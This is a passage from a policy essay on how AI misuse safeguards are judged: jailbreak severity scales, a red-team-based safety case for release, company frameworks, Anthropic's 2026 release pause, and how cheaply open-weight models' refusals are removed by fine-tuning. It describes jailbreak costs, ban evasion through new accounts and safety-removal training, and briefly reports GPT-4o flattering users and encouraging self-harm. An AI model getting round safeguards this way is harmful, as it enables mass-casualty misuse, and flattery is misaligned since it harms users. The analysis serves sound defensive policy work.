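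An older scale, 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, avoids the problem by leaving out the baseline. It rates how easily a user can adapt a technique to other forbidden subjects and how accurate and detailed the output is. A jailbreak's score would not fall just because other tools had improved. But a precise answer copied from a library book could score as well as one available nowhere else, so the scale seems a worse guide to what needs urgent attention.

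### Whether the axes suit biology

Anthropic designed the scale for hacking, and some of its assumptions may fail for biological weapons. Testers can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works, as Saebo and colleagues did. Nobody can safely test instructions for a biological weapon this way, so rating the capability gain would depend much more on expert opinion. Breadth may also deserve less weight, because a technique that unlocks a single step could be catastrophic if an attacker could not manage that step alone. Repairs to the safeguards also come too late once a disease is spreading.

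Assessors could partly address this by raising the level of a narrow but dangerous jailbreak. The CNAS axes are general enough to cover several fields, but each field would still need its own description of a severe result, written by people who know the field.

The effort a jailbreak takes is easier to compare across subjects than its consequences. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. This cost is a useful measure of the safeguard, but it does not measure how much damage the attacker could then do.

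### From a score to a response

No CJS level includes an instruction to withdraw a model. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. CNAS lists possible responses, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities and cutting off public access. It says that higher risk warrants a stronger and faster response, but does not specify which level of risk would justify which response.

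A good reason not to make withdrawal automatic is that jailbreaks with the same score can take very different amounts of time to fix. Suppose 200 people a day would use either of two CJS-3 jailbreaks to do harm, and the developer can fix the first in a day but needs six weeks for the second. Leaving the model on until the fix is ready would allow 200 misuses in the first case and 8,400 in the second. Withdrawal makes much more sense in the second case, but both may get the same score because the time needed for a fix is only an optional reason to raise the level. The decision should also consider how many honest users would lose the model.

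An authority could still announce in advance who decides at each level and how quickly. The US government has an official scale for cyberattacks, which runs from white (unconfirmed or insignificant) to black (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives). The scale is part of a draft plan for how agencies would coordinate their response, as Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, but there is no such plan for jailbreaks.

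The CJS scale has made little visible progress since July. Anthropic's page still called it an early draft in late November, and no government appears to have adopted it. That month *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, still listed the lack of a "common measuring stick" among the main problems. It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would apply to models, not jailbreaks, so a regulator would still have to decide how serious a bypass must be before a model no longer has the safeguards its level requires.

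## From the effort of a bypass to a decision to release

A severity scale rates a bypass after someone has found it, but a developer has to decide whether to release a system before then, knowing that someone will probably find a way past its safeguards. The developer needs an argument that the safeguards will still stop enough misuse.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through such an argument for an imaginary developer. Three of the six authors were at Britain's AI Security Institute. The developer has to show that the large-scale harm its model adds, with safeguards in place, will not exceed a threshold chosen in advance.

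### From red-team hours to a level of risk

The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that a misuser would need answered to cause a disaster. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, in any order and using anything a real misuser could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards).

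Each red-teamer's result is a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. This is more useful than the time of the first failure alone, because two safeguards might both first fail after six hours, but one could then let everything through while the other forced the attacker to start again for each new request.

The developer feeds these curves into what the paper calls an uplift model. Its typical misuser is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. In simplified form, the model calculates:

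added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the AI model − chance without it)

Safeguards reduce the added risk by taking up the misuser's time. Suppose a novice who makes five requests a day to an unprotected model has a 4 percent chance of success after 50 requests, or ten days. If bypassing the safeguards for those requests takes another 100 hours, or 12.5 eight-hour working days, the novice needs 22.5 days to reach the same 4 percent, and anyone who would have given up sooner never reaches it.

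The developer releases the model only if the added risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing after release, because far more people are then looking for ways to bypass the safeguards and some will share what they find.

### A thousand would-be misusers

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people a year would try to misuse a model to cause a disaster. If getting past the safeguard took ten minutes, 950 of them would do it. If it took an hour, 700 would, and if it took 100 hours, only 20 would. Each person who gets through is one percentage point more likely to succeed than without the model. The developer decided in advance to accept no more than 0.5 additional disasters a year.

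If the safeguard takes ten minutes to bypass, 950 people succeed and the model adds 9.5 disasters a year, 19 times the limit. If it takes 100 hours, 20 people succeed and the model adds 0.2 disasters a year, which is below the limit, so the developer can release the model even though the safeguard is imperfect.

Then one of the 20 publishes the method, and anyone can copy it in ten minutes. If the developer does nothing, the safeguard is now no better than the weak one.

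Fast patching limits the damage. If the developer takes 30 days to block the method, and harm builds up evenly while the method works, the total for the year is about 0.96 disasters, almost twice the limit. Blocking it in one day reduces the total to about 0.23. The total reaches the limit at just under 12 days of exposure a year, which could come from one slow repair or 11 published bypasses that the developer blocks within a day each.

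Account bans work differently, because they can make a bypass slow again even after everyone knows it. Suppose a misuser needs 55 answers and the developer detects and closes each account after five answers. The misuser needs 11 accounts, ten of them replacements. If a replacement takes five minutes to open, the whole bypass takes an hour and 700 people still get through. If strict identity checks raise the time per replacement to ten hours, the bypass takes 100 hours again.

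| Situation | Effort per person | Additional disasters a year (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguard | 10 minutes | 9.5 |
| Strong safeguard | 100 hours | 0.2 |
| Bypass published, never fixed | 10 minutes | 9.5 |
| Bypass published, fixed after 30 days | 10 minutes for 30 days, otherwise 100 hours | 0.96 |
| Bypass published, fixed after one day | 10 minutes for one day, otherwise 100 hours | 0.23 |
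| Published and unfixed, with bans but easy new accounts | 1 hour | 7 |
| Published and unfixed, with bans and strict identity checks | 100 hours | 0.2 |

Bans help only if the developer notices the misuse, which is easier once the bypass method is public. Neither bans nor patches work on a model that people have already downloaded.

The example probably makes a published bypass look more urgent than it would be for a slow project such as developing a weapon. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. Because each misuser still needed weeks or months of work, the risk took three months to pass the threshold. The hypothetical developer had promised to respond within one month, so it would have acted in time. But the three months depend on the simulation's example settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month promise arbitrary.

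### What the developer measures and what it guesses

The effort of a bypass is the only input that the developer measures at all directly. Banning red-teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so in the paper the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust for methods that the team cannot legally use, which presumably include buying stolen identities.

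The developer can test the unprotected model's dangerous capabilities to partly measure how much it helps, but experts have to convert the results into a chance of success. The developer can also measure how long its own patches take.

The remaining inputs are expert guesses: how many people will try each year, how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed without AI, and how much damage a success would do. The result depends heavily on how many persist. In the example, the developer guessed that 20 of the 1,000 would spend 100 hours on a bypass. If the true number is 60, the model adds 0.6 disasters a year and should not be on sale. That number is plausible, because anyone ready to spend months on a weapon might well spend another 100 hours on a bypass.

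The paper describes its uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and says it makes six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative", meaning that developers can choose values that overstate the risk. This protects the public if the guesses are wrong, but a developer that does it for every input may withhold an AI model that is safe enough, and the paper warns against "crying wolf".

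The method assumes that misusers need many answers over days or weeks, which gives bans and patches time to work. If a handful of answers is enough, or the harm follows within days, even a quick repair may come too late, and the paper leaves that problem open. The method is also harder to apply when there are many routes to harm, because no set of test requests can cover them all. Hacking often has both problems. The paper suggests testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work, on the grounds that attackers who cannot get help with those probably cannot get help with harder ones.

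Although the calculation relies on guesswork, writing it down lets critics of the decision point to the number they think is wrong. The developer can then work out whether correcting it would change the result.

### What the companies' own rules require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published rules or methods for deciding when a model's safeguards are good enough. They use parts of this argument but define the threshold much less precisely.

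OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit requirements. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. At the High level, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. At the Critical level, they must also do so during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

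For biology, the framework measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. This baseline is fixed, so it avoids the problem with the severity scale, whose baseline moves.

Under the framework, staff write a report on the safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership makes the final decision (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025), and a committee of the board provides oversight.

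In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. The company had already paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold but continued smaller ones. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI also promised to revise the framework because it wanted an approach that covered training as well as release.

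Anthropic's rules have changed more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy matched capability levels with required protections, called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

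Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. It called the policy a voluntary framework and said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect in July, is organised around a safety roadmap and published risk reports, with rules for outside review of those reports. The safety levels have moved to an appendix. The policy now seems to rely more on explaining each decision and less on requirements fixed in advance.

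Google DeepMind described its reasoning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research paper separate from the company's formal Frontier Safety Framework. The approach is to justify each release with a safety case showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". The safety case can rest solely on the model's lack of dangerous abilities, but once the model has them, it has to rest on safeguards, as it does for Clymer and colleagues.

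"Sufficiently minimize", "acceptable" and "tolerably low" take the place of the 0.5 in the example, but none of them is a number. OpenAI comes closest, because it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't specify how probable such harm may be before it withholds a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, similarly calls the High standard very vague and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

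A good reason to leave the limit vague is that a precise one would be misleading when most of the inputs are guesses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. But a company that sets no limit before testing can choose one after seeing the results, when it already has a finished model to sell.

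OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

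### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei called for laws to slow the development of the most powerful AI. He also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Eadicicco (2026) also reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

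Some press coverage confused the release pause with a different decision in the same essay. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That delay lasts until January at the earliest, while the release pause has no announced end date and depends on the classifiers. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

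The release pause is close to what would follow from the safety case. A classifier can be good enough for one model and inadequate for the next, even if it is just as hard to bypass. In the example, 20 people got past the strong safeguard, and each became one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster. If a more capable model raised that to three points, the same 20 people would add an expected 0.6 disasters a year, and the developer would have to hold the model back until it had a better safeguard.

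Anthropic appears to be putting effort into the problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei called the delays costly. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day, so investors were apparently not alarmed.

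However, the passage about the pause gives neither the standard nor the test results that fell short of it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the classifiers fell short, or check the company's judgement when it decides they are ready. Anthropic's decision in November was much like the government's in June, when it stopped the release of an Anthropic model without publishing a standard for jailbreaks.

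### Who should judge the safeguards

The obvious objection to letting companies judge their own safeguards is that they make money by releasing models. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a stock market flotation completed less than two weeks before Amodei's essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf argued that a race for customers and investment is likely to produce the worst outcomes. In a newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers, but not enough to delay the flotation.

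The guesses in the safety case make this conflict of interest worse. A company can justify releasing a model without falsifying any tests if it believes that 20 people would persist rather than 60, and nobody could prove it wrong. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the imaginary developer tries to keep bias out of the testing by hiring red-teamers who own no shares in the company and paying them a bonus for breaking its safeguards. But the developer still collects the expert guesses and makes the final decision itself.

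Companies can reply that outsiders know too little to decide well, because developers hold the records of refusals, bans and patches. The British institute, for example, could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. An outsider with poor evidence may also be too strict, as the US government arguably was with Fable 5.

This reply is right about the safeguards but weaker on the rest of the calculation. A developer has no special knowledge of how many people want to build a biological weapon or how long they would keep trying. Police and intelligence agencies probably know more about both, so neither side has all the evidence.

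Placing outsiders inside the company is one way to combine what the two sides know. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, as well as testing by government agencies or organisations that they license. He had already called for mandatory government testing in June, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance.

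Access alone gives evaluators no power over the decision to release. Amodei had compared Anthropic's monitors to bank regulators, but Karpf pointed out that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who thinks a classifier is too weak can tell the company, and perhaps the public, but cannot stop the release under a voluntary arrangement.

Legal liability would give companies another reason to be careful. Amodei argues that companies that fail to take reasonable care should remain liable for the harm they cause, even if they complied with AI regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability is not enough by itself because the incentives are misaligned. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Liability seems especially weak against the largest disasters, since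 no company could pay for thousands of deaths and the payment would come too late for the victims.

The shortage of evidence looks easier to fix than the conflict of interest, because a company can hand over its logs and test results but will still have a stake in whether its product goes on sale. The developer should therefore run the tests and supply the data, while an outside body sets the threshold, questions the guesses and has the power to refuse release. Patching would have to stay with the developer, because a repair that has to be ready within a day cannot wait for outside approval.

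## Models that anyone can download and alter

Patches and bans cannot affect a private copy of a model. Whoever decides to publish a model's weights therefore has to expect that some people will use the model without its safeguards, and that nobody can reverse the decision.

### Why removal is cheap

Filters are the easiest safeguards to remove because they are separate programs, so a person with their own copy of the model can run it without them. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but Proud and Fram (2026) explain in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that the underlying capabilities stay in the parameters after refusal training. Someone who wants a compliant model therefore doesn't have to teach it chemistry or programming. A short round of fine-tuning can remove the refusals with a tiny fraction of the data and computing that produced the model's knowledge.

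Users can even weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. A clinic that retrains a model to summarise patients' notes could also make it more likely to answer questions about poisons.

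The best-known figures for the cost of removing a model's safeguards are now mainly of historical interest. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Qi and colleagues compromised OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, and the researchers altered it through the fine-tuning service OpenAI sold to customers.

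More recent evidence suggests that removing safeguards is still cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even if a model resists thousands of steps of harmful retraining, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Removal also takes less skill than it used to. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that removal required a good understanding of a model's internals until late 2025, when somebody published software that automated it. The number of newly altered models then rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

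The largest open models are still hard to alter and run because of their size. Retraining one takes a lot of computing and expertise, and running one at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. About 41 percent of the altered models that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. The altered models that people can run most cheaply are therefore usually not the most dangerous ones. But a large model has to be retrained only once, because whoever does it can publish the result.

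### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People download it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. If someone found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not make anyone switch.

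A hosting site can delete a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but motivated people can still find copies elsewhere or use ones they have saved.

Deleting a model from a website is much less effective once others have copied it. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other people had repackaged these models an average of 2.4 times each, mostly in compressed form so that they would run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had published 52 percent of the 8,164 compressed copies. One of these accounts has since disappeared from the site, along with its models, but this does not affect copies that others hold.

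These figures count entries in a library, not users. An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), identified 11,598 altered models on Hugging Face with an average of 15,461 downloads each, a total of about 179 million. The typical model probably had far fewer, because even the tenth most popular had more than 2.5 million. One person or automated system can download the same model many times, so the number of users must be much lower than 179 million, though nobody knows how much lower.

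Download counts don't measure how much harm people do with altered models. 10a Labs also found 1,643 published applications that used or recommended altered models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, such as those for fraud or writing malware. The rest could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes. Many were general chatbots, whose users may want only fiction or frank conversation that an ordinary model refuses to provide.

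### A release decision that assumes the safeguard will fail

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this approach is flawed because a determined attacker will not use the released version. The researchers worked at OpenAI, and before the company published gpt-oss-120b, they built the version of it that such an attacker would want.

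The researchers imagined an attacker who could not create a comparable model from scratch but had technical experts, good training systems and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. Such an attacker is far more capable than someone who spends tens of dollars to remove refusals. The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

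For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web and solve specialist problems. It then tested the model on planning, on the practical knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down, and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The model's scores rose substantially on many of the tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. OpenAI also compared it with a version of o3, one of the company's closed models, that did not refuse either. The altered model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by a single point, and it remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open model.

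The extra training on 264 practice challenges hardly improved the model's hacking, and it still scored below o3 on every test. In simulated computer networks, both models failed every task unless they got hints. Most of the trained model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, rather than a lack of knowledge about hacking.

OpenAI used these results to judge whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's High level of capability, at which its rules require strong safeguards. Since o3 was below that level, the altered model probably was too, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI also used the results to judge whether the release would make much more biological capability available to everyone. On most of the biology tests, at least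 one existing open model from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological risk but would not substantially advance what open models could do, and OpenAI published the weights.

This is a sounder basis for a decision than a refusal rate, because the argument holds even if every safeguard fails. The comparison with other open models was also cautious. The researchers did not give those models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated their abilities and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

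The conclusion that the model stayed below the High level is less secure. The researchers acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product. The result covers only what people could do with the weights in 2025, but the weights will still be available in 2030, when someone may be able to improve them with newer methods.

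Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer had reported such tests before release. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level. A developer that followed OpenAI's reasoning would then have to keep the weights of such models private.

### Making removal harder

The most promising defence is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because retraining can't restore what the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

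OpenAI had less success filtering the training data for gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been similarly cut. The two did about equally well in biology, and the researchers concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins". This is consistent with the better results elsewhere, since a model trained on half as much data about a subject can still learn most of it.

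Filtering has other limits. A model trained without material on a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper. Filtering also seems to work better for whole fields of science than for simple behaviour such as abusive language. For hacking it may be impractical, because the knowledge needed to attack a computer is hard to separate from that needed to defend it.

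Developers would also like to remove dangerous skills from a finished model, since they may discover some only in testing. Inventors of methods for doing this often report that the methods survive retraining on thousands of harmful examples or more. But when other researchers attack the same methods, the best last for only several hundred steps of retraining, according to Casper and colleagues.

In November 2026, Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tested whether existing methods could remove one ability from a model, leave related ones intact and resist attempts to restore it. They used harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, such as facts about geography and film directors, and the ability to program in Perl. No method met all three requirements, because the models still recognised facts they no longer stated, lost related skills, or regained what had been removed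 after a little retraining. The largest model they altered had 8 billion parameters, so the methods might work differently on leading models. The researchers concluded that a safety case for an open model can't yet rely on this kind of removal alone.

Even a much better defence could be undermined by people sharing altered models. Suppose a new technique raised the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $200 to $20,000. Most misusers would probably give up if each had to pay that, but one person can pay it and publish the altered model. If that model got 15,461 downloads, the average in the 2025 survey, the cost would be about $1.30 per download. Such a defence protects the public only if defeating it costs so much that nobody who can afford it wants to share the result.

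### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of any restriction depends partly on how soon an open model will match the best closed ones. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Using data from other organisations, AISI puts the gap in general ability at four to eight months.

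The gap varies by subject. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley in July by approaching the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Yet according to Webster, American and British government testers rated the top Chinese models significantly behind in hacking ability.

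The lag between open and closed models also matters for decisions about closed models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to only a few partners because it was so good at hacking. If open models stay four to seven months behind, people will be able to download a comparable model between October 2026 and January 2027, and some of them will remove any refusals its developer builds in.

### Judging an open model as if it had no safeguards

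On one view, an authority should ignore an open model's safeguards and consider what its most dangerous users could do with it. Harris (2023) made an early version of this argument in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, opposing any exemptions for open models and calling for a pause on new releases until removing a model's safety features cost about as much as training a similar model. No open model comes close to meeting that condition. Toh and Jain would leave simple models open to everyone but keep the weights of the most capable ones private, with access only for vetted organisations.

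The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also says that developers should assess the most dangerous version of a model that a well-resourced attacker could make. It divides models into three zones. Developers can publish green models in full, should release yellow ones only in stages or to selected users, and should hold back red ones. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because it could be misused. Selected security partners tested it first, then customers could use it online, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so it is partly praising its own conduct. Staging gives the developer a last chance to withhold the weights, but once they are published, anyone can alter the model as easily as one released all at once.

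When open models were weak, they could pass a worst-case test without any safeguards, as gpt-oss did. The best ones may no longer be able to, because they are now close behind closed models. OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025. If open models trail by four to eight months in biology as well, the leading ones reached a similar level between November 2025 and March 2026. A strict authority might therefore have had to refuse some of the major open releases of 2026.

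The gap also limits what such a refusal achieves. Suppose publishing a model would lead to 50 extra break-ins a month, and a developer in another country will publish an equally capable one six months later. Refusing the first release prevents 300 break-ins but makes little difference after that. That may well be worth doing, particularly if software companies use the six months to repair flaws. For a biological weapon, six months without an attack is valuable but may be too short to prepare vaccines or other defences.

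### Waiting for proof of marginal risk

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, as Toh and Jain report. But it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open-weight models and to act as their abilities grow.

The main argument for this position is that restrictions are certain to take away benefits but may prevent little harm. Open weights let researchers check a developer's claims, let hospitals keep patients' data on their own computers, and let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. If criminals could do the same damage with existing tools, a restriction would remove these benefits without reducing the harm.

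However, the narrow gap leaves little time to gather proof. If a regulator needs a year to show that a model is causing harm, newer open models will have overtaken it by then, and the regulator won't be able to recall the old one. Small increases in risk can also add up over successive releases, so Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, although marginal risk was part of their own case for releasing gpt-oss.

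An altered open model can also add risk even when closed models are several months ahead. How much it adds depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. It may add fairly little for skilled hackers, since experts got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on hacking within hours. But it could be much more useful to someone planning a biological attack, even if it is eight months behind, because Anthropic's red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the company's weapons classifiers.

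The agency's conclusion was reasonable when open models were further behind, but its advice to build up monitoring holds up better today than its finding that restrictions were premature. Waiting for proof of harm suits products that a regulator can withdraw, but an open model can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded it. For an open model near the High level, it would make more sense to require the developer to show before release that the altered version adds little risk.

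### Leaving open models unrestricted

Opponents of restriction point out that closed models have the same weakness. The attack that cost less than $0.20 worked through a company's own fine-tuning service, and Gomes argues that limiting downloads doesn't fix that problem. This is a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services too, but it doesn't make the two kinds of model equally risky. A company can detect harmful fine-tuning on its own service and cut the customer off, as Toh and Jain note, but nobody can do that to a person with a private copy.

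Gomes also worries that if governments restricted open models, some people would turn to informal channels or to foreign suppliers with less oversight. Poorer countries would lose one of their few routes to advanced AI, since research that Gomes cites found that only 30 countries have public cloud services that offer the necessary chips. To address the risks of open models, Gomes proposes building controls into AI chips that could verify how people use the chips. These controls would take years to have much effect because the chips already in use lack them.

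A stronger argument for open models is their use in defence. Security teams can run an open model on their own systems, adapt it, and use it to find flaws without waiting for a company's approval. In June 2026, the US government's order against Fable 5 took a useful tool away from defenders as well as attackers, whereas an open model would have stayed available.

As the gap between closed and open models shrinks, criminals and defenders without access to the best closed models both get something nearly as good sooner. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos to repair their software before attackers had a similar model, but that head start lasts only about as long as the gap. Four to seven months may be enough to repair a website, but many hospitals and factories take longer to update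 their equipment.

Commercial interests complicate the dispute. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models. Some signatories publish open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Developers of closed models stand to gain from restrictions. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as Trump adviser David Sacks say greater scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies.

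Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Amodei (2026), denied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had ever advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he does want mandatory safety testing for all capable models, open or closed, according to Quartz (2026). Applying the same test to both kinds would be fair as long as the testers examine the version that a misuser would have. They would test a closed model with its filters on, using whatever jailbreaks they could find, and an open model in its altered form.

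### The rules in the United States, the European Union and China

The US government was still considering what to do about open models in late July 2026. The options included sanctioning Chinese developers accused of training their models on the answers of American ones, and banning American companies from using Chinese open models. No federal rule against publishing a model's weights appears to have followed by early December. The voluntary testing scheme that President Trump's June order created does not prohibit publishing a model.

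The export controls that shut down Fable 5 would be much less effective against an open model, which no company can switch off. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. A ban on business use would have a similar weakness, because companies would obey it but criminals could keep downloading the model.

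The European Union allows open releases, and its AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training the model took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of open models above that threshold must test and protect them much as they would closed ones. However, the Commission's power to order a recall has little effect once people have copies.

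The European rules leave a gap for safeguard removal. A person who alters someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computing to qualify, as Gomes points out. Many of the small models that people alter most often may also fall below the threshold for systemic risk. The original developer can therefore comply fully while someone else strips the safeguards without taking on these duties, although other laws still apply to how people use the altered model.

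China's position matters most in practice because most of the capable open models are Chinese, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). Hedlin wants the United States to invest in safer open models of its own. The Chinese government encourages open releases. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and control. By mid-August the authorities had not stopped the release of any leading model, though Webster has no doubt they could.

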